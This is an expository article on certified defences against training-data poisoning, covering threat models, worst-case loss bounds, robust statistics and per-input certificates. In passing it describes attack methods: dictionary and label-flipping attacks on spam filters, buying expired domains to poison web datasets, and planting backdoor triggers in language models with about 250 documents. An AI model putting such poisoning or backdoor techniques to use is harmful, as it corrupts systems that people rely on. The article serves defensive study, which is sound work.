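# Certified defences against training-data poisoning: worst-case analysis and guarantees for single test points

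## Poisoning attacks and why testing cannot rule them out

In supervised machine learning, a training algorithm takes a collection of examples, each an input paired with a label, and produces a model that predicts labels for new inputs. For a spam filter, the inputs are emails and the labels are "spam" and "legitimate". Training adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the labelled emails well. A new email that the trained filter has to classify is a test input. Some systems train several models, together called an ensemble, and combine their predictions, often by majority vote. Many of the known defences against poisoning use ensembles.

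Poisoning, or a training-set attack, means changing the data a model trains on to change what it later predicts. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that a message is or is not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how groups of spammers exploited this by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as not spam, hoping to shift the boundary the filter learned. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

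*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, measures how few emails an attacker might need to poison SpamBayes, an open-source filter that gives each word a spam score. The raw score is the share of spam emails that contain the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate emails that contain it. The attacker sends emails that each contain an entire dictionary. The filter correctly trains on them as spam, which raises the score of every word in them. For example, in an inbox of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, a word that occurs in two spam emails and 20 legitimate ones has a raw score of 0.09. After 101 dictionary emails, its score is 0.83. In the experiments, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones made the filter useless to most users, because it sent their legitimate mail to the spam folder. The attack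 emails made up only 1% of the training emails but a much larger share of the text, since about 200 of them hold more than six times as many words as the whole original inbox.

### What the attacker changes, and to what end

The dictionary attack inserts new examples. In label flipping, the attacker gives wrong labels to existing examples, roughly as the false reports to Gmail did. In clean-label attacks, the attacker alters the inputs but the labels stay correct. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives malware detection as a realistic setting for clean-label attacks, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, while antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label.

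A correctly labelled example can also do harm, though how it does so is less obvious. One technique is feature collision, which *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, lists among the representative attacks. The attacker alters a picture of a dog, for example, until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a particular picture of a cat. Training teaches the network to label the altered picture "dog", and because the two representations are so similar, the network gives the cat picture the same label.

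Inserting new examples is often the easiest way to poison a dataset. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) observes that systems constantly collect new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, whereas editing stored data means breaking into the system first. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a project that openly urges website owners to feed faulty code to the crawlers that gather training data for AI companies. Web-scale datasets also make existing examples easier to replace, because many of them are lists of links, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what its links return. *SAGE* cites earlier work that found an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way, or about 40,000 of its 400 million image–text pairs.

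In a backdoor attack, the attacker first plants training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small patch on an image or an odd phrase in a text, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model behaves normally until the attacker adds the trigger to a test input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents where a trigger phrase precedes gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. At these sizes, the number of poisoned documents therefore describes the attacker's task better than their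 percentage of the training data does. The experiments do not establish whether this holds for much larger models.

Attackers also differ in what they want. The dictionary attack ruins the filter for everyone, and Steinhardt, Koh and Liang compare attacks on overall accuracy to denial of service. Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack. For example, a contractor who wants the filter to block a rival's bid could send the victim spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed just 30% of the words in the targeted email changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. Vassilev and colleagues point out that routine performance monitoring usually detects attacks on overall accuracy. An attack on one chosen input barely changes average accuracy, so a good average is no evidence that such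 an attack hasn't happened.

Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker alters only the test input, without changing the model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of spammers who misspell telltale words to get past a trained filter. Their misspellings don't affect how the filter treats other people's mail. Poisoning can alter any of the model's parameters, and therefore any later prediction. Backdoor attacks require access to both the training data and the test input, because the attacker must plant a trigger during training and present it again at test time.

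### The threat model as a set of datasets

To prove anything about poisoning one first has to fix what the attacker can do. A threat model is the exact statement of what the attacker may change, how much of it, and what the attacker knows. The "how much" is the budget r, the largest number of training-set changes allowed. Together, the permitted kinds of change and the budget define a set: every training set the attacker could produce. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, write it as

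B(D, r) = { D′ : |D ⊖ D′| ≤ r }.

Here D is a training set and |D ⊖ D′| is the size of the symmetric difference, the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn D into D′. Altering one example counts as two changes because it deletes the old version and inserts the new one.

Other threat models count or limit the attacker's changes differently, so a budget of ten means quite different things in different papers. For label flipping, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) considers all lists of labels that differ from the original in at most r places. Each flip counts as one change, whereas the symmetric difference would count it as two. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) defines one set in which up to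 n examples may change but no feature may move by more than a fixed amount, and a much wider set in which the attacker may replace up to n examples with arbitrary points.

It also matters whether D is the clean data, which is the training set before any attack, or the received data, which the defender holds. Mohgaonkar and colleagues start from the clean labels and consider what an attacker could turn them into. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, work backwards from the received data. If an attacker contributed at most ten examples, the clean data is the received data with at most ten examples removed, and the defender can reason about all the candidates without knowing which one is correct. The two starting points are closely related under the symmetric difference, because the received data lies within r of the clean data exactly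 when the clean data lies within r of the received data.

With the set in hand, the attacker's problem takes one line. Write A(D′) for the model that training produces from D′, and J for whatever the attacker wants to increase. J might be the number of errors on a test set. For an attack on a single input it might be 1 if the prediction on that input changes and 0 if it does not. The attacker wants to

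maximise J(A(D′)) over all D′ in B(D, r).

The attacker's problem is hard because the training algorithm A usually solves a minimisation problem itself, searching for the parameters that give the smallest error on D′. The attacker therefore faces an optimisation problem that contains another, known as a bilevel problem. Every change to D′ changes the inner problem, and in general the only sure way to learn the effect is to train again. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) begins from this nested form even though logistic regression is among the simplest classifiers in use.

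Work on certified defences generally assumes that the attacker knows both the training data and the algorithm. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) acknowledges that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, but notes that an attacker could use a surrogate dataset drawn from the same source, and that the assumption yields a worst-case analysis. Steinhardt and colleagues appeal to the principle, which cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that security should not depend on keeping the system secret. They add that a determined attacker can often work out the necessary details anyway. Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power. These assumptions do not make a guarantee harder to prove, at least where training involves no random choices, because the proof must cover every dataset in B(D, r) however the attacker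 picks one.

### Counting the possible attacks

Could a defender simply try the attacks and see whether any of them works? Suppose the training set has 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the attacker may flip ten labels. The number of ways to choose the ten examples is

(60,000 × 59,999 × … × 59,991) / 10! ≈ 1.7 × 10⁴¹.

Each flipped digit can take any of nine wrong labels, which raises the total to about 6 × 10⁵⁰. Even ignoring the choice of wrong label, a machine that trained and tested a billion models every second would need over 10³² seconds to check every case, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Label flipping with a budget of ten is also a mild threat model. If the attacker can insert examples with real-valued features, the set of possible poisoned training sets is infinite and cannot be tested exhaustively.

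The number of possible datasets quickly becomes too large to train on each one. Drews and colleagues give an example with 13 points, from which an attacker may have removed up to two. That makes 92 possible datasets, few enough to train on them all. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals, there are about 10²³.

Real attack algorithms follow gradients or rules of thumb towards a damaging dataset, and they try only a tiny fraction of the possible datasets. A search that finds a dataset that changes the prediction proves that the prediction is not robust, but a search that finds none leaves the attacker's maximum unknown, because the best attack found so far is only a lower bound on it. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that the space of possible attacks is so large that a defence's success against known attacks cannot show that it will stop a new one. Later attacks did break defences that had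 looked sound in testing.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proven upper bound on the same maximum, the most that any attack within the threat model can achieve. The proof does not have to check the possible datasets one by one. For example, a deliberately crude classifier might ignore its input and always predict the most common label in its training set. If 31,000 of the 60,000 training emails are labelled "spam" and 29,000 "legitimate", each flipped label reduces the lead of 2,000 by at most two, so no choice of 999 flips can change the prediction.

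The argument is harder to find for useful classifiers, but it can cover just as many possibilities. Drews and colleagues built a tool called Antidote for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no tests. In 90 seconds, it proved that a tree's classification of one image of a handwritten seven would stay the same with up to 192 poisoned examples in the training set. Checking every possibility by retraining would have required about 10⁴³² datasets. This kind of proof, which covers the prediction on a single test input, is called a pointwise certificate.

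A certification method is sound if every guarantee it issues is true, and complete if it finds every true guarantee of the stated kind. For the crude classifier above, a method that certified 1,200 flips would be unsound, since 1,001 flips are enough to overturn the prediction. A method that certified only 500 would be sound but incomplete, and one that certified 999 would be both sound and complete.

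A certificate must be sound, but it can be useful without being complete. When an incomplete method fails to certify a prediction, an attack may exist, or the method's bounds may just be too loose, and the defender cannot tell which from the failure alone. Antidote is incomplete because it replaces the exact set of possible training outcomes with a larger set that is easier to compute with, and some robust predictions fail the test on the larger set. Completeness takes a lot of computation. Sosnin and colleagues achieve it by writing the data changes, the entire training run and the final evaluation as a single optimisation problem, which they demonstrate on small models.

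Even a sound and complete certificate covers only the attacks in its threat model. The limit of 999 applies to flipped labels. Each inserted "legitimate" email reduces the lead by only one, so the same classifier withstands 1,999 insertions. Its limit is also 1,999 in the symmetric difference, where a flip counts as two changes. The conversion is easy in this toy case, but in general a guarantee against flipped labels extends to inserted examples only with a further proof. Backdoors need similar care, because an image with a trigger pasted onto it is a different test input from the original and needs its own guarantee. The number of changes a certificate covers must also reflect what the attacker can do. A proof that a prediction survives ten changed examples is of little use against somebody who has bought the domains behind 40,000 of them.

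## Bounding the average loss under the worst attack

A certificate for a classifier that always predicts the most common label takes one line of arithmetic. Steinhardt and colleagues derived one for linear classifiers, which are still simple but widely used. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The certificate gives an upper bound on the classifier's average loss over all test inputs, whatever examples the attacker inserts into the training data.

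Loss measures how badly a model does on an example. The experiments use support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear classifiers that minimise the hinge loss. If s is the score and the correct label y is +1 or −1, the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y × s).

The hinge loss is zero when the score has the correct sign and a size of at least one. When the sign is wrong, the loss is at least one. The average hinge loss is therefore at least the error rate, so a proof that it stays below 0.09 also proves that the classifier gets fewer than 9% of inputs wrong.

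The threat model allows only insertions. The attacker sees all n clean examples and adds up to εn more, so the budget r is εn. With ε = 0.3 and 10,000 clean examples, the attacker can add 3,000, which make up 23% of the received data.

### Filtering before training

A single inserted example can sometimes change a linear model by an arbitrary amount, so the defender first filters the data, then trains on what remains. The feasible set F contains every possible example that would pass the filter, whether or not it appears in the data.

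Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters and combine them in their experiments. The sphere filter discards an example that lies too far from the centre of its labelled class, which is the average of that class's inputs. In high dimensions the sphere has to be large, because small differences in many features put even ordinary examples far from their centre. An attacker could then place an example that far from its centre in the direction of the other class. The slab filter prevents this by limiting how far an example may lie from its centre along the line that joins the two centres.

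The main derivation requires a filter that the attacker cannot influence, such as a list of permitted words for text documents. The experiments use an oracle filter, which relies on the true class centres. No real defender knows these exactly, but the oracle is a useful test case because an attack that gets past it suggests that filters that have to estimate the centres are also vulnerable.

### Deriving the bound

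D denotes the clean data, P the inserted examples that pass the filter, and L(θ; S) the total loss of a model θ on a set of examples S. The attacker wants the trained model to have a high average test loss. The derivation replaces this loss, step by step, with a quantity that a computer can evaluate.

The average test loss should be close to the average loss on the clean training data, (1/n) L(θ; D), as long as the model does not overfit. Adding the losses on the inserted examples can only increase the total, because no loss is negative:

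(1/n) L(θ; D) ≤ (1/n) L(θ; D ∪ P).

The right-hand side is convenient because it is almost exactly what the defender minimises in training. The one difference is that the filter also discards some clean examples. If their absence barely affects the model, the defender in effect picks the θ with the lowest loss on D ∪ P, and the worst the attacker can do is

M = max over P in F of [ min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D ∪ P) ].

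Steinhardt and colleagues call M the minimax loss. It still has one optimisation problem inside another, but the attacker now maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises, so the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. In M, the attacker commits to P and the defender then fits a model to it. If the defender had to commit first, the attacker could respond to the model and would do at least as well, so swapping the order gives a number at least as large as M.

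The swap also makes the attacker's problem much easier. Against a fixed model, every inserted example contributes its own loss regardless of the others, so the best attack is to insert εn copies of the one feasible example with the highest loss. The result is

U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any example in F),

and M ≤ U(θ) for every model θ.

For example, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any feasible example. With ε = 0.3,

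U(θ) = 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

Whatever the attacker inserts, the defender could still choose this model, whose total loss on all the data, divided by n, is at most 0.09. Training minimises this quantity, so it is also at most 0.09 for the trained model, and so is that model's average loss on the clean examples alone. The proof only needs the first model to exist, so the trained model may be very different from it.

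### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation contains two approximations, so U(θ) is a certificate only to the extent that both hold. One is that the test loss is close to the clean training loss. A standard theorem limits the gap if the defender caps the length of the weight vector at ρ and no input is longer than R. With 13,000 examples, the gap is at most about 0.03 × ρR with 99% probability. This limit is not negligible compared with a bound of 0.09, although the actual gap may be much smaller.

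The other approximation assumes that discarding clean examples barely changes the model. This is plausible for a mild filter, but an aggressive one might throw out the unusual examples that a classifier needs to learn. A stricter filter reduces the worst feasible loss in U(θ) but makes the approximation less reliable.

The argument also requires a convex loss. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest value, so training cannot get stuck somewhere worse. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum even though a much better model exists. Steinhardt and colleagues say their upper bounds are no longer valid in that case. Later methods bound average loss in other ways, through differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example, or by bounding the training computation itself, as in *Abstract Gradient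 Training* (2025).

### An algorithm that produces both a bound and an attack

Any θ gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a loose one. To find a good θ, Steinhardt and colleagues use online learning, in which a learner updates its model after each new example. The algorithm starts from a model with all weights at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Find the feasible example on which the current model has the highest loss.
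2. Compute U(θ) for the current model, and keep the result if it is the lowest so far.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the example from step 1.

After εn rounds, the algorithm returns the lowest value of U(θ), written U\*, and the εn examples it found. These examples are a candidate attack. If the attacker inserts them and the defender trains on the result, the loss on the combined data is a lower bound on M, since M is the maximum over all attacks. M therefore lies between this loss and U\*.

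The two bounds approach each other as the average regret per round shrinks. Regret is the total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen with hindsight. The loss in each round is the average clean loss plus ε times the loss on that round's attack example. Since that example was the worst one for the current model, the round's loss is exactly U(θ). The best single model in hindsight minimises the loss on the clean data and all the collected attack examples together, so it is the model the defender would train under the candidate attack. The average regret per round therefore equals the average U(θ) minus the loss that the attack achieves. The lowest U(θ) cannot be above the average, so U\* exceeds the attack's loss by at most the average regret.

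The average regret of a good online learning algorithm shrinks towards zero over successive rounds. For this algorithm, it falls at least as fast as 1/√(εn), up to a constant, so quadrupling the data at least halves the guaranteed gap. The matching attack shows that a high U\* reflects a real weakness of M, not just a loose proof. The attack does not correct for any error in the approximations that connect M to the test loss.

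### Image data and text data under an oracle filter

The first experiments use MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which has 1,800 images of dogs and fish that a neural network has already converted into 2,048 features each. With ε = 0.3 and the oracle filter, the certified error is at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. The strongest attack reached only 4% error on either dataset. The search for the worst example did not require inserted inputs to be real images, which can only make the bounds more conservative.

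The candidate attack did more damage than two older kinds of attack. Copying clean examples and flipping their labels was too weak, and moving the inserted points by gradient descent seemed to get stuck in local minima. A defender who tested only those two would have underestimated the danger. Most of the points in the candidate attack on MNIST-1-7 sat close together at the edge of the feasible set, although the algorithm could have spread them out.

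Text was much easier to poison. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 reviews, and each review's features record which of 89,527 words it contains. Adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every inserted example passed the oracle filter. Most of the words are weak evidence of whether a review is positive, so they give the attacker more features to manipulate without moving the two classes further apart. The upper bound is also much looser for text, because the algorithm computes it as if fractional word counts were allowed. A valid attack must use whole numbers, but the exact problem is too hard to solve at this size. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, later raised the IMDB error to 29% with the same share of poison.

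The difference between datasets has a fairly simple geometric explanation. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, attacked linear classifiers that had no filter. With 3% poison, the best attack on an SVM raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7 and by 31.9 points on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate emails. They also measured each dataset along the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes. On MNIST-1-7, the distance between the class centres was 6.25 times the standard deviation within the classes and 23% of the range in which the attacker could place points. On Enron, it was 1.18 times the standard deviation and 1% of the range.

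Suya and colleagues also prove a bound with the same two parts as U(θ): the clean loss, plus ε times a loss that grows with the attacker's range. The bound is low when the classes are well separated, which keeps the clean loss low, and the attacker's range is narrow. Filters help by narrowing that range, but on Enron the sphere and slab filters together only reduced the error under attack from 34.8% to 28.8%. The measurements show a correlation across seven datasets, and Suya and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

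### When the attacker can move the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the received data, which may already contain poison. The poisoned examples can then affect both the model and the centres that the filter uses to accept or reject examples. On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues found an attack that puts nearly all its points in one place, well outside the original feasible set. These points pull the estimated centre of their class towards them, which rotates the slab until it includes them. The test error rose from 1% to 40%, compared with a certified limit of 7% for the oracle filter. On Dogfish, the test error rose from 1% to 22%.

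The upper bound is also harder to compute for this kind of filter. Repeating a single example is no longer the attacker's best response, because each choice of examples changes what the filter lets through. For an SVM with the sphere and slab filters, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that four distinct points are enough, and they find the best positions with a standard convex method. But they search for the best division of the poison among the four points by random sampling, which might miss the true maximum. The bound and the attack are also no longer guaranteed to meet. With at most 5% poison, the method still puts the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 at 0.12, so the filter fails only when the attacker controls enough data to move the centres substantially.

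Even for a fixed filter, the calculation needs the clean data, because both D and the oracle's centres appear in it, so someone who has only a possibly poisoned dataset cannot run it. Steinhardt and colleagues present the method as a way to assess a defence at the design stage. A team building an image classifier could compute the bound on several trusted image datasets and choose a filter that does well on all of them. The bound applies to those datasets, so confidence in the deployed system depends on how closely its data resembles them.

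### Guarantees from robust statistics

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, offers guarantees for the data a defender actually receives, but it requires an assumption about the clean data. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) assumes the attacker can inspect the clean examples and replace any fraction ε of them. The method trains a model and then computes the gradient of each example's loss, which is the direction that example pushes the weights. To do serious damage, poisoned examples need large gradients that point in a consistent direction. The method therefore finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, discards the examples that stand out along it and trains again.

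If the loss is convex, training finds the exact minimum, and the set of permitted models has a fixed size, then the final model's average loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times σ√ε. The parameter σ limits how much the gradients of clean examples vary in any direction. The bound doesn't grow with the number of features, whereas simple outlier removal tolerates a smaller share of poison as features are added. But the theorem doesn't specify the constant, and the defender cannot check σ without clean data, so the theorem cannot give a figure like 7% for a particular dataset.

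The Enron experiments are therefore better evidence of practical performance than the theorem. With 1% poison, the filter kept the error to at most 7.34% under all 96 variants of the attack, while the error with other filters reached between 13% and 20%. With 3% poison, the error with this filter reached 13.53%, because some harmful examples looked normal until others had been removed. A third round of filtering brought the error back to 7.4% or less on the attacks that had raised it. These figures hold only for the attacks tested.

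Learning theory gives bounds directly on the error rate. Suppose the attacker replaces a fraction η of the examples, and the learner picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the received data. The true labelling rule makes mistakes on at most a fraction η of this data, so the chosen classifier does too. In the worst case, all these mistakes fall on clean examples and the classifier is also wrong about every example the attacker removed, so its error on the original data is 2η. With enough data, the error on new inputs is at most slightly above 2η.

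A classifier that sometimes answers at random can guarantee an error below 2η, which is impossible for one that always gives the same answer to the same input. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that the best possible guarantee is 1.5η in general and η if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, for example from a large, trustworthy unlabelled sample. Blanc's method for reaching η was too slow to use. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) replaced its search with online learning and, like Steinhardt and colleagues, used low regret to prove their guarantee. Their algorithm is efficient if the learner has a fast way to find the classifier with the fewest mistakes. That task is intractable in the worst case for linear classifiers, so they give a separate algorithm for well-behaved distributions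 such as Gaussians.

### Attackers who adapt during training

All the guarantees so far assume that the attacker acts once, before training. But many systems keep learning from new data, and an attacker can watch how the model responds and adjust the attack. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied filters for a classifier that updates after every example. They showed that if a filter only limits the length of inputs, an attacker who can insert examples anywhere in the stream can bring the model close to any chosen target. The number of insertions needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The slab filter did much better, provided that the defender computed the class centres from clean data beforehand.

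In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derived a certificate that does not depend on a particular attack strategy. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned example with probability ε and a clean one otherwise. The attacker sees the model's entire history before choosing the poisoned example z from a permitted set. The certificate bounds the attacker's long-run average success.

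The proof uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible setting θ of the model's parameters. For any choice of λ, let

c = max over θ and z of { expected λ(θ′) + loss(θ) − λ(θ) },

where θ′ is the setting after the next update. Rearranging shows that the loss at each step is at most c plus the expected fall in λ. When these inequalities are added up over many steps, the rises and falls in λ cancel, except for the difference between its first and last values. Divided by the number of steps, that difference shrinks to nothing if λ is bounded. The long-run average loss is therefore at most c, however cleverly the attacker adapts.

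For instance, a learner estimates an average whose true value is 0, and every clean example is 0. Each update moves the estimate θ a tenth of the way towards the new example, the attacker may send any value between −1 and 1, and the loss is the distance |θ|. The update shrinks |θ| by a tenth, and with probability ε the attacker can add back at most 0.1. If λ(θ) = 10|θ|, the expected new value of λ is at most 9|θ| + ε, so c is at most 9|θ| + ε + |θ| − 10|θ| = ε. With 5% poison, the average error cannot exceed 0.05. An attacker who always sends 1 causes an average error of exactly 0.05, so the bound is tight.

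For realistic problems, Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions, which lets them compute bounds for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with 1% to 5% poison. The losses under three kinds of attack always stayed below the certificates. They also used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Poor settings left a model much more vulnerable to poisoning.

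In another experiment, Bose and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Such ratings may come from anonymous users, so an adaptive attacker is a realistic concern. But the reward model was linear, and its features came from a language model that the attacker could not alter. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. Like the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, their certificate also requires knowing the distribution of clean data. To work around this requirement, they tuned the settings on related tasks, such as telling fours from nines, before using them to tell ones from sevens.

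### One failure inside a good average

An average loss of at most 0.09 still allows up to 90 mistakes on 1,000 test inputs, and the bound does not identify which inputs those could be. An attacker who wants to get one particular email past a spam filter only needs that email to be among the mistakes. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies targeted attacks of this kind.

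Tightening the bound would not solve the problem. Ruling out even one mistake among 1,000 inputs would require an average hinge loss below 0.001. U(θ) cannot be lower than the average loss on the clean training data, and even on MNIST-1-7 the SVM had an average test loss of 0.03 before any attack.

The proof that an ordinary classifier cannot guarantee an error below 2η also illustrates why a low average error does not ensure good predictions on every input. Blanc describes two labelling rules that agree on every input except one, x\*, which makes up a fraction 2η of the data, or 10% if η is 5%. The attacker flips the labels on half of the copies of x\*, so the received data looks the same whichever rule is true. A classifier that always gives x\* the same label is wrong on 10% of the data under one of the rules. A classifier that tosses a coin for x\* has an average error of 5%, the best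 that any method can guarantee, but its prediction on x\* is worthless. Most real inputs are far rarer than x\*, so errors on them affect the average even less. If a particular email makes up one in a million of those a filter receives, misclassifying it every time adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate.

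## What a guarantee for one test input says

A bound on the average cannot protect any one input, so *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "pointwise" defence, which gives a guarantee with every prediction. The paper recommends it for loan and parole decisions, where each person needs their own guarantee.

Write A(D)(x) for the prediction on a test input x after the algorithm A has trained on the dataset D. A pointwise certificate at budget r is a proof that

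A(D′)(x) = A(D)(x) for every D′ in B(D, r).

The guarantee means that no training set within r changes of D leads to a different predicted class for x, even if the attacker knows x in advance. The certified radius of x is the largest r for which a method can prove this.

For example, a spam filter might classify a new email x by counting the labels of all training emails within a fixed distance and predicting the more common one, with ties going to "legitimate". If 14 spam emails and five legitimate ones lie within that distance of x, the filter predicts "spam" with a lead of nine. Each insertion or deletion changes the lead by at most one, so the lead is still at least one after any eight changes. Inserting nine legitimate emails near x would produce a tie and change the prediction, so the radius is exactly eight. Another email, with three spam neighbours and two legitimate ones, has a radius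 of zero under the same filter and training set.

The true limit is unknown for most models. A certificate gives a lower bound on it, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended neural network on Dogfish, one test image at a time, and changed the prediction on more than 99% of the images by flipping at most 23 labels for each. The true limit for those images is therefore at most 22 flips. Terminology varies, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues use "certified radius" for the true limit and call a certificate exact if it reaches that limit.

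### Guarantees that hold with high probability

The definition treats A(D)(x) as a single answer, but training often involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data can therefore classify x differently even without an attack. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) fixes the random seeds so that the same data always produces the same model.

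Another solution is to define the prediction as the class that random training produces most often. This class depends only on the data, but finding it exactly could take an impractical number of training runs. The defender instead trains a limited sample of models and estimates how often they predict each class. An unlucky sample can make the estimated radius too large, so Liu and colleagues define a version of the guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − η. Here η is the maximum chance that the defender's sampling produces a false certificate. If the certificate is true, every attack within the radius fails, so η is not the chance that a given attack succeeds.

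With η = 0.001 for each input, a test set of 10,000 inputs may contain up to

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

false certificates on average, and the defender cannot tell which they are. This average does not depend on whether the errors are independent. When all the certificates come from the same sample of models, they probably are not, so one sample might give no false certificates and another might give many.

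Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, bound the probability that any of their certificates is false. They train 1,000 models on random subsamples of the data and divide a total failure probability of 0.001 equally among the 10,000 test inputs, so each certificate has at most a one in ten million chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of these probabilities, so all of them are true with a probability of at least 99.9%.

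The stricter requirement shortens the radius only slightly. Suppose all 1,000 models choose the same class for x. If the true share of models that choose it were p, a unanimous sample would occur with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰. This is below 0.001 for any p under 99.3%, and below one in ten million for any p under 98.4%. The defender must therefore assume a share of 98.4% instead of 99.3%. Jia and colleagues found that the total failure probability had fairly little effect on their results.

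A deployed system, however, has no final test set. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, point out that the errors accumulate as a service answers more queries. If the whole allowed failure probability is divided among 10,000 inputs, none is left for the next one. Their certificates involve no sampling, so η is zero.

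### Clean data and received data

Published radii usually come from clean datasets. Chen and colleagues run all their experiments on unpoisoned data and note that this is common for certified defences. A radius of eight then means that an attacker who makes at most eight changes to the clean dataset cannot alter the prediction.

In practice, the defender has only the received data, but the calculation is the same. For example, Rosenfeld and colleagues' algorithm takes a training set whose labels may be adversarial and returns a prediction and a radius. If the clean data is within that radius of the received data, training on the clean data would have given the same prediction.

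Both readings follow from one theorem. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prove theirs for any two training sets T and U. If |T ⊖ U| is no larger than the radius computed from T, training on T and training on U give the same prediction for x. The theorem does not require either set to be the clean one. Let C be the clean data and R the received data:

- With T = C and U = R, the theorem limits what an attacker can do to a known clean dataset, as in a benchmark.
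- With T = R and U = C, it connects the prediction that the defender has to the one that clean training would have given.

The symmetric difference between C and R is the same in both cases.

The defender sees only the received data, so the radius they compute can differ from the radius for the clean data. In the neighbour-vote example, the clean data gives a lead of nine and a radius of eight. An attacker who inserts six legitimate emails near x reduces the lead to three. The prediction is still "spam", as the clean radius guaranteed. But the defender computes a radius of two, so they cannot rule out that six changes have altered the prediction.

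An attack of k changes can reduce the true limit r by at most k, because every dataset within r − k changes of the received data is within r changes of the clean data. To be sure of certifying a prediction against ten changes after an attack of ten, a defender therefore needs a true limit of 20 around the clean data. A benchmark result at a budget of ten shows that the prediction would survive, but not that the defender could still prove this from the poisoned data. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) uses the stricter standard of counting an input as protected only if the learner can still issue its guarantee after every attack within the budget.

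A large radius around the received data is not evidence that the data is clean. If the attacker inserts 40 legitimate emails near x, the filter predicts "legitimate" with a lead of 31. Ties also go to "legitimate", so 31 changes cannot alter this prediction, and its radius is 31. The theorem still holds because the clean data is 40 changes away, outside the radius. The defender needs an outside reason to believe that the attacker made no more than 31 changes, such as a cap on the number of emails each account can contribute.

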